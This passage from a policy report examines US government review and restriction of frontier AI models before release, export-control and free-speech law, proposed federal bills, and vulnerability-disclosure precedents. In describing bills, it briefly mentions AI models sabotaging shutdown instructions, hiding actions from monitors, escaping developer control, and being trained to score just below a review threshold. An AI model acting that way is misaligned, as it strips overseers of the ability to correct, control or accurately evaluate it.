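Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Commerce cited. The first covers military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but Commerce applied the restriction to everyone in the world who wasn't a US citizen or lawful resident. Commerce also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would assist. The second provision allows interim controls on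 emerging technology that is essential to national security.

Even if Commerce could control Fable 5 as a technology, it isn't clear that Anthropic exported it by answering a foreigner's question. The rules treat the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. But a person using Fable 5 never sees its weights or source code. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The Harvard essay therefore calls it a "considerable stretch" to treat a chatbot's reply as a release of the model.

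Commerce could respond that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. A skilled person can partly reconstruct source code from a compiled program, but the deemed-export rule still excludes compiled code. The comparison is reasonable, but a court might not accept it because distillation may be easier and more valuable than reverse engineering.

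Commerce had other options, each with its own difficulty.

| What the government could control | Argument for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | They are the technology itself | A hosted model's weights stay on the developer's servers, so the control would mainly affect its foreign employees |
| Use over the internet | Users could distil the model | The bureau has treated cloud services as outside the rules |
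| Dangerous answers | Instructions for making a controlled item, such as attack software, may count as technology | The June letter named two whole models and no particular kind of answer |
| Dealings with foreigners, under sanctions law | Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services | Congress exempted "informational materials" from these sanctions |

Writing on 15 June, before the letter was public, Rozenshtein (2026) was more willing to accept the government's position in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, and found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Rozenshtein argued that a ban on all foreign use would make sense only as a precaution, if Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop the dangerous answers. Rozenshtein also pointed out that the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to extend export controls to remote use of controlled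 technology. The House would have had little reason to pass it if existing law clearly covered remote use.

Export controls are also limited because they restrict only foreigners, a fact that Anthropic's worldwide shutdown obscured. A developer that could check users' nationality in real time might comply with a similar letter and keep its American customers. It would still lose its foreign market and the work of many of its researchers, which may be enough to make it agree to a government request.

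### Prior restraint and court review

A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before it happens. American courts presume that classic prior restraints are unconstitutional and allow them only when the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. If releasing a model counted as speech, a company might use this rule to challenge an order delaying the release.

Mark and Scher doubt that a First Amendment challenge to an approval requirement would succeed. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people use it to write, but not its weights. If a court treated a model as speech, they expect it would regard the requirement as an administrative prior restraint, which is easier to defend if the process has proper safeguards. The law is unsettled. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a licence requirement for publishing encryption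 software, and a district court agreed that software could be speech, but the case never produced a binding precedent.

This reasoning supports a licensing system that Congress has created, with set procedures for companies that object, more than it supports the June directive. Commerce imposed the directive's restriction through a private letter, with no published standard for lifting it, so a court that saw the model as speech would find few safeguards.

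A company's options in court depend on what the government did. If it received a letter like Anthropic's, a company could argue that remote use isn't an export, that a rule about military intelligence in certain countries can't cover all foreigners, or that the restriction violates free speech. It could also claim that the government, without a fair process, took away something the company was entitled to. Mark and Scher advise regulators to define that entitlement clearly. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on challenging federal agencies, so a company would have to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

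A company that has agreed to a government request, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, can't easily sue over its own decision, and the June order creates no rights that a court could enforce. Customers may sue instead, as Legion Legaltech did in Washington on 23 June. It argued that using a hosted model isn't a release and that Fable 5 is protected informational material. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. An intervention this short can do most of its harm before a judge rules, and the case may be moot by then.

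Some critics would accept a power to block models if Congress defined it. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government uses blunt tools because it lacks a standard evaluation process and proportionate remedies. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* is more sceptical of intervention because all software has vulnerabilities, so a government that may shut down a model for having one could shut down any model.

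### How officials and developers choose trusted partners

There are no published criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as possibly one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America" and reports confusion about the programme outside the administration. The law firm A&O Shearman advised interested companies to contact the relevant agencies "proactively". This is sensible advice when there are no criteria, but this approach favours companies that already have lobbyists and lawyers in Washington.

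The choice of partners could matter a great deal because the order sets no limit on how long they may have a model before everyone else. Just Security notes that the government and a developer could agree to restrict a model to partners indefinitely. Conner gives the hypothetical example of the administration secretly approving the Republican National Committee as a partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. Published criteria would make such a choice much harder to hide.

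Smaller developers also complain that their largest competitors have seen rules that they haven't. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies attended the briefing. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely excluded smaller and open-source developers from the preview. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, sent a letter asking the White House to publish the framework.

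The reported exemption for open-weight models weakens this complaint, since a developer loses less by not seeing rules that don't apply to it. But companies working with open weights told Nolan they weren't sure whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Officials have also discussed extending the framework later, and these companies can't prepare for that without knowing what the framework requires.

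The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the function each organisation performs. A hospital network or power company could then see whether it qualified, and a rejected applicant could point to a specific criterion.

The Defense Department would also appoint independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's security centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. According to the proposal, an extra assessor would add delay and expense. Using these centres would also do more to make the process independent of developers than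 of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and already pays them.

### The request to test before AISI

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

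A senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before developers shared the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". AISI had nevertheless tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before their release. Those tests are compatible with the official's account if US agencies got access first each time, but they don't fit an older policy of keeping unreleased models from AISI altogether.

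Anthropic appeared to comply. It withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI and limited the model to a set of US organisations. It said it was working with the government to add domestic and foreign partners. OpenAI declined to comment.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had then reversed the request. According to Reuters' account of that report, published in the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give AISI early access without conflict with the administration. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Two days later, Conner still listed sharing with foreign governments among the framework's open questions.

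The US argument for going first has some merit. If a model can find flaws in American government systems, each additional organisation that holds it is another possible source of a leak. But testing in sequence leaves the second tester less time before the planned release. OpenAI used AISI's findings to fix GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards before launch. If AISI had started several weeks later, OpenAI would have had to delay the model or release it with fewer fixes. Giving the model to both governments at once would avoid this, though it would increase the risk of a leak.

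### Who supervises the testers

The administration has also brought its own testers closer to the White House. It renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October it was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The two men's offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Officials who might want to restrict a model would therefore supervise the people whose tests could justify or undermine the restriction.

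ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Critics fear that political officials could alter or suppress its findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and without published results, outsiders would struggle to detect political interference.

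### The NSA's double role

The NSA's director helps set the classified standard for a covered frontier model and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside this process has the expertise and authority to catch mistakes. A wrongly set threshold would either burden harmless models or let dangerous ones avoid review.

The NSA's other work creates a further conflict. It protects sensitive US government systems, but it also breaks into foreign ones, and unrepaired software flaws help it do that. If a covered model found a serious flaw in a popular operating system during the government's 30 days, the NSA could report it, and the maker could then repair it for everyone, including the NSA's foreign targets. Keeping the flaw secret would leave American users exposed to anyone else who found it.

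The government decides whether to disclose such flaws through an interagency procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which sometimes allows agencies to keep them secret. It isn't clear how that procedure applies to flaws that officials find using a developer's unreleased model. The order's vulnerability clearinghouse, which the Treasury leads, could pass reports to software makers, but only if agencies submit them.

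A secret flaw becomes less useful once a model is released publicly, because other people can then use the model to find it. The NSA could therefore benefit from a longer period of restricted access even when defenders would not. It is not publicly known whether the NSA has used a submitted model for its own operations or sought a delay for this reason. This conflict of interest could still lead a developer, especially one with foreign customers, to withhold information that testers need.

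Involving the NSA still makes sense because it knows how skilled states attack computer networks, and its staff can compare a model's abilities with classified information that a civilian tester may not have. But Representative Lori Trahan argues that AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency", where people can see and question it. One option is for the NSA to advise on attacks while a civilian body decides which models to cover.

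### What secrecy protects

A published benchmark could help attackers by revealing which systems the government considers most vulnerable, and detailed results would show them which model was best at a particular attack. A developer that knew the exact threshold could also train its model to score just below it. A list of trusted partners would identify organisations whose accounts were worth stealing, which may be why OpenAI didn't name the alpha testers for GPT-6 Astra. Developers also have reason to want confidentiality, because reviewers may see trade secrets and details of weak safeguards.

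Central control also has advantages. In an emergency, officials can act faster than a court or a public consultation, and they can give a model to a water company or a rural hospital that no developer would have chosen. They can also compare models from competing companies, which would not willingly share unreleased work with one another.

These reasons for secrecy apply to test questions, detailed results and perhaps the names of partners, but not to the procedure. The government could publish how to apply, which office decides, how long a decision takes and how a company can object, and none of this would tell an attacker anything about a model. The framework is reportedly unclassified. Most staff at AI developers have no security clearance, according to a commentary in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, so stronger secrecy may also prevent many of the people building a covered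 model from learning how the government will judge it.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) supports the voluntary order but warns that a review based on classified benchmarks could "grow teeth later". Kristian Stout, the center's innovation policy director, fears that a future administration could use the review to pressure developers over lawful content or draw them into surveillance. Developers would struggle to resist such pressure if they couldn't show that officials had departed from a published rule.

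## What must developers tell governments under other laws and bills?

Laws in the EU, California and New York require developers of the most capable models to give information to a regulator or the public, but none sets a waiting period before release. China does make companies wait, though mainly to check the content of a chatbot's answers. The UK has no notice law for AI models. Several US bills and proposals from 2026 would let the government or a court halt a dangerous model, while allowing other models to launch without delay. Only some of them limit how long a halt can last.

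### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the notice can arrive months before release. The notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold, although the developer may add reasons for an exemption.

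The two weeks are therefore a deadline for notifying the Commission. They don't entitle the Commission to two weeks of access to the model or require the developer to delay release after notifying it.

The Commission learns much more from the model report, which developers promise to write if they sign the EU's voluntary code of practice. The report describes the model's risks, tests and safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. Signatories must send it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, by the time they put the model on the EU market. A signatory acting in good faith can send a short interim report by then and the full one up to 15 business days later. Signatories must then keep the report up to date. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes OpenAI's commitment to reconsider the reports on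 its most capable models at least every six months, and to revise them if further training changes what a model can do.

The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A signatory has two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Nobody can recall published weights, so the EU's strongest remedy is least effective for open-weight models, for which notice before release would matter most.

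### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. State officials can therefore read the report when the public does, which may be the day of release.

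The state gets some information earlier. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Developers do not have to delay a launch because of any of these reports.

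New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators first passed would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

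Because the regimes overlap, developers can use much the same documents to comply with several of them. METR (2025) published an example safety framework that draws mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the EU's and California's rules.

### China and the United Kingdom

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The provider submits the assessment to the regulator's provincial office, which can test the model before passing the case to the national level. The measures call this a filing, but in practice a company waits for the regulator to accept it before launching.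 The measures set no time limit, so the regulator decides how long that takes.

The assessment focuses on the content a model produces. Under the national standard, a provider tests its model on a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering topics such as political speech, discrimination and infringement of rights, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. A model could pass and still be very good at finding software flaws. The measures also exclude development and internal use, and don't clearly cover publishing weights for people abroad to download. If a provider breaks the rules, officials can order it to correct the problem or suspend the service, and can impose penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws.

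In the UK, AISI gets early access only through voluntary agreements. The government said in the King's Speech of July 2024 that it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, later said a bill would make the existing voluntary testing commitments legally binding. The government has not introduced the bill. A developer breaks no British law by withholding a model from AISI, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 after the White House's request.

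### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft that the two released in June. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws. TensorFeed objected that the draft would replace California's penalties with an incident-reporting duty that had "unspecified teeth".

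Under the July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer that breaks the reporting rules could owe up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary of commerce within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

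The bill would require developers to publish a transparency report before or at deployment, as California does, but it would not make them wait before a release. Giving a model to vetted users would usually count as deployment, unless the main purpose was to develop or evaluate the model. A developer that gave out the model under confidentiality rules for security reasons could postpone publishing the report, but would have to send it to the under secretary by the time those users got the model. For a programme like Project Glasswing, this would guarantee officials a document before general availability, but not access to the model.

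Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or release after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk would have to be present or impending and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model would have to help with a weapon in ways not publicly available, evade control, or carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

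The secretary could first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination, lasting up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand. A final order would require a full written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it on the basis of a new finding. Together, the two orders could keep a model off the market for 135 days before any renewal. The secretary would have to end an order early once the developer met its conditions or the risk had passed. A developer could also ask for a rapid hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to the federal district court in Washington. The penalty for disobeying an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day.

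An order could be limited to certain people, uses or channels of access, so officials could lawfully restrict a model to vetted users. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that section 8 would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If section 8 had been law in June, the Commerce Department could still have acted against Fable 5, provided it could show such a risk. But it would have had to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting the order, which Anthropic said the June letter did not do.

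Commerce might not learn of a danger in time, because it would have no right to test each model before release. The bill relies instead on licensed private evaluators, which only the largest developers (those with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years) would have to hire. An evaluator would have continuous access to records and staff, and would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours of concluding that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Its regular reports, however, could be six months apart.

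### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu introduced a narrower bill on the same day, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require large providers of hosted AI to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Senator Jerry Moran has introduced the bill in the Senate. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that Moran had proposed a separate bill in late June to make developers report safety incidents.

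An order could follow only after an incident outside testing, so a test result showing that an unreleased model could build dangerous exploits would not be enough. The listed incidents include a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. Unintended conduct also qualifies if it kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

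The bill gives no maximum length for an order. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider and would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. Providers would have 15 days to report an incident.

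### Anthropic's two proposals

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* on 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department restricted its models. Its proposals would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to publish a system card with each significantly more capable model, report on their overall risks every six months, and tell a government agency about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

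Anthropic's proposal would have let an agency stop a developer from releasing further models if the developer hadn't published the required documents, if its outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards. The agency could also have done so if the evaluator hadn't had enough time or access, though the proposal set no fixed number of days for evaluation. In extreme cases, the agency could have restricted a model already on the market.

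Anthropic suggested several ways to limit this power. One would require the agency to sue before imposing anything, except for temporary measures in an emergency. Another would bar the agency from relying on its own assessment of the risk.

The draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, kept the strictest of these limits. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the trigger is a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A court-ordered halt would last 45 days, according to Rijo's *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026).

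That matches the FRONTIER Act's provisional order, but under Anthropic's draft a judge would have to agree before the 45 days could begin. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the court would not defer to Commerce or the evaluators and would have to weigh the harm an order might do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft didn't require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

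Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them. They would still have to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that no other agency or official could suspend a model. Hashim also thinks the draft has better rules on company security and on models that escape containment, but considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall.

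Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Cimino described the draft as a translation of the June framework that left out some things Anthropic wanted. The draft takes its court procedure from the framework but departs from it on state law. In June, Anthropic opposed overriding state laws without a rigorous federal replacement. After what happened to Fable 5, the company had good reason to want a judge involved. But a judge who must first hear a detailed technical case may not rule in time to stop an open-weight release, which no later order can undo.

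### OpenAI's deadline for testers

The proposal closest to a statutory access window is OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for federal law published on 2 June. Khan (2026), in a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the plan's central rule as a mandatory CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could not block the model, and if CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release it anyway.

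Khan objects that the strength of such a requirement depends on CAISI's capacity to keep up with every new model. The deadline protects developers from indefinite delay, but it also benefits them if the agency is short of staff. Khan suggests that the government could run the assessments itself, since there are only about five leading developers.

None of these proposals has become law. Semafor reported in September that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing another bill, described as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said it would address catastrophic biological and nuclear risks.

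### Should the law set a waiting period?

The main argument for a statutory period is that it would stop developers from cutting testers' time short when a competitor was about to launch. Under the EU code and SB 53, developers can send the most useful document on release day, too late for an official to ask for a fix. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, Dario Amodei compares AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, which must pass safety tests before sale. A common period would also treat all developers alike, unlike the improvised restrictions of June.

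The main argument against a fixed waiting period is that it would delay harmless models as long as dangerous ones and could still end before testing was complete. Letting the agency extend the period would allow more time for tests, but would make the system close to licensing. Khan also warns that compulsory evaluations could become an obstacle for start-ups reaching the frontier, and Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would lock in its dominance.

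An emergency power avoids most of this burden, but it works only if someone sees the danger before release. The FRONTIER Act would be stronger if it also gave testers early access to the few models most likely to need an order. The advocacy group ARI makes the related point that the government must keep its own authority to act when private evaluators fail.

| Law or proposal | What the developer must provide, and when | Duty to wait before release | Who can halt a model, and the main penalty |
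|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice (in force) | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold; model report by release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | None | The Commission; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Public report by release; incident reports to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | None | No power to halt; up to $1 million per violation |
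| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Public report by release; incident reports to the state within 72 hours | None | No power to halt; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| China's interim measures (in force) | Security assessment and filing with the internet regulator before a public launch | Yes in practice, with no fixed length | The regulator can suspend the service |
| UK | Nothing by law; voluntary access for AISI | None | No dedicated power |
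| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Public report by release; incident reports to Commerce within 72 hours | None | The commerce secretary, for 45 days, then 90 days, renewable; up to $10 million per violation per day |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Incident reports to Homeland Security within 15 days | None | Homeland Security, after an incident, with no fixed limit; up to $20 million a day |
| Anthropic's June framework (proposal) | System card at general release; incident reports within 15 days | No fixed period, but evaluators need enough time | An agency, possibly only through a court; penalties that rise with global revenue |
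| Anthropic's leaked draft (October) | Evaluators report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours | None | A federal court, at Commerce's request, for 45 days |
| OpenAI's June blueprint (proposal) | Model to CAISI for evaluation before release | Until CAISI finishes or its deadline passes | CAISI cannot block a release |

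## How do notice periods work for software vulnerabilities?

None of the AI laws in force sets a fixed waiting period before release, but people who find software flaws have used fixed notice periods since 2000. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the software's maker about a flaw privately and publishes the details once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. Usually no law requires either side to keep to the deadline, but the maker hurries because the finder has promised to publish.

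### From report to publication

The finder writes up how the flaw works and how to reproduce it, then sends the report to the maker. If the maker is hard to reach, or several makers share the flaw, the finder can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC decides whether to take the case, contacts the maker and plans a publication date. It helps develop and test a patch, and helps notify "downstream" makers, which build the flawed code into their own products. If the maker never replies, CERT/CC tries to warn the downstream makers itself, sends the maker a last reminder and then publishes the flaw.

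Until the set date, everyone who knows about the flaw observes an embargo, an agreement to keep it secret. A patch can end the secrecy early, because attackers compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Project Zero (2019), Google's team for finding serious flaws in widely used software, therefore regards a public source-code patch as roughly equivalent to publishing the flaw.

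### 45 days or 90 days

CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October of that year it would publish every flaw 45 days after it was reported, whether or not a patch existed. CERT/CC's current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the 45-day period but lets CERT/CC decline or delay publication. CERT/CC considers 45 days a tough deadline for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires changes to a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

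Project Zero gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Before the team existed, its researchers had let makers choose the publication date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. From 2021 until November 2026, the team followed a "90+30" rule. If the maker released a fix within 90 days, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users could install the fix. A maker that had almost finished a fix could get 14 extra days, but the team still published the details by day 120. If attackers were already exploiting the flaw, the maker had seven days to fix it.

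Neither Project Zero nor CERT/CC used a formula to set its deadline. Project Zero wanted one that was ambitious but achievable. It also publishes a full technical description, often with code that demonstrates the flaw, so it has more reason than CERT/CC to allow time for a patch.

CERT/CC and Project Zero also disagree about whom to tell during the embargo. CERT/CC generally informs anyone it trusts who can help solve the problem, and sometimes operators of critical infrastructure that it believes are at risk. Project Zero tells only the software's maker by default. It has seen wider sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

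That policy leaves downstream makers uninformed. A phone company, for example, can't ship a repair for a graphics chip if it doesn't know that the chip's maker has one. Willis (2025) called the resulting delay the "upstream patch gap" and announced a trial to shorten it. Within about a week of each report, Project Zero would publish the maker's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the extra pressure on makers but pointed out that Google is not neutral, since it competes with many of the companies it names.

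### When the maker misses the deadline

If the deadline passes without a fix, Project Zero publishes the details and labels the report "Deadline-Exceeded". If a maker refuses to fix a flaw, the team publishes at once, which gives makers a reason to assess reports carefully. The team had extended its deadlines in only 10 of 2,103 cases by July 2025.

Project Zero argued that publishing an unfixed flaw made little difference to attackers in the short term. Most of its reports describe one link in a chain of exploits, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could usually find another flaw to use. Patches also tended to arrive soon after a missed deadline. The argument depended on exploits being slow and expensive to build, and AI has made them faster and cheaper to build.

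Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* shows that, by 3 November 2026, six of the team's reports from that year had passed their deadlines without a fix. Five of them concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products. The two oldest dated from 17 March. The team evidently does not exempt its employer, which partly answers Schneier's objection. However, public embarrassment had not made Google meet the deadline in those five cases.

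### Do deadlines speed up repairs?

Makers meet most of Project Zero's deadlines. Of 1,927 closed reports from the years when the grace period was available, they fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period. Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a patch. It counts 96.9% of the reports as fixed on time, but the figure would have been about 85% without the grace period. Many makers evidently plan around the deadline and finish close to it.

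These figures don't show what makers would have done without a deadline. The team does report that one maker's responses became 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. But some makers have prioritized Project Zero's reports over reports without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for other flaws, some of them possibly more serious.

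Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled a software maker that weighs the cost of patching quickly against the harm to its customers, but bears only part of that harm. Such a maker typically patches later than would be best for society. In the model, a shorter protected period can lead it to patch sooner, and more time doesn't always produce a better patch.

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) used records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus to test how disclosure affected the release of real patches. They estimated that disclosure raised a maker's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Makers also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were quicker than commercial companies.

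The result depends on statistical adjustment. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering data, plotted how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 stayed unpatched. Its simple comparison of public and private reports did not match the popular belief that publicity speeds up repairs. Such a comparison can mislead, because people may be more careful to keep the worst flaws private, and makers would hurry to fix those anyway. The 2010 study also measured the effect of actual disclosure, not the threat of it. It is reasonable to infer that a credible threat has a similar effect, but this remains an inference, and the data are more than 20 years old.

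Publication also helps attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied attacks on decoy computers and found that attacks spiked after the release of a patch for a previously unknown flaw. The patch protected people who installed it, but it also revealed the flaw to attackers, who could use it against everyone else.

### The Spectre and Meltdown embargo

The hardest test of these rules came from Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in processors. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and carrying them out in advance. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its fast memory. Meltdown let attackers use those traces to read the operating system's protected memory, and Spectre let them trick other programs into leaking their secrets. Together, the flaws affected almost every computer and phone in use.

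Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the problem to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. No company could fix it alone, because chip makers had to change the processors' built-in code, operating-system makers had to rewrite how their systems handle memory, and cloud companies had to update their machines. Project Zero extended its deadline, and the companies agreed to disclose the problem publicly on 9 January 2018.

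The chip makers largely decided who else to tell. Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and other big companies had months to prepare, while many smaller cloud providers and several open-source operating systems got late notice or none. Linux developers later complained that Intel had kept the companies working on Linux from talking to one another.

Intel did not tell the US government, and later explained to Congress that it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told some Chinese customers, including Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told American officials, which raised the possibility that the Chinese government had learned of the flaws first. No evidence emerged that it had used them. CERT/CC had not been told either. It first publicly advised replacing the affected processors, which was impractical for almost everyone, but soon advised installing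 updates instead.

The embargo ended a week early. Linux developers work in public, and in late December outsiders noticed them rushing through an unusually large change to memory handling without fully explaining it. The Register published a story about a processor flaw on 2 January, and Google and the chip makers released the details the next day, 216 days after the first report. By then, two other teams had independently found Meltdown.

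Even after seven months, some of Intel's first updates made computers restart unexpectedly, and on 22 January the company told customers to stop installing them. The embargo gave the largest cloud companies time to protect many users before the flaws became public. But the participants chose whom to include based on commercial relationships, and the agencies responsible for advising everyone else had to start their work from news reports.

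### Rules that require notice to a government

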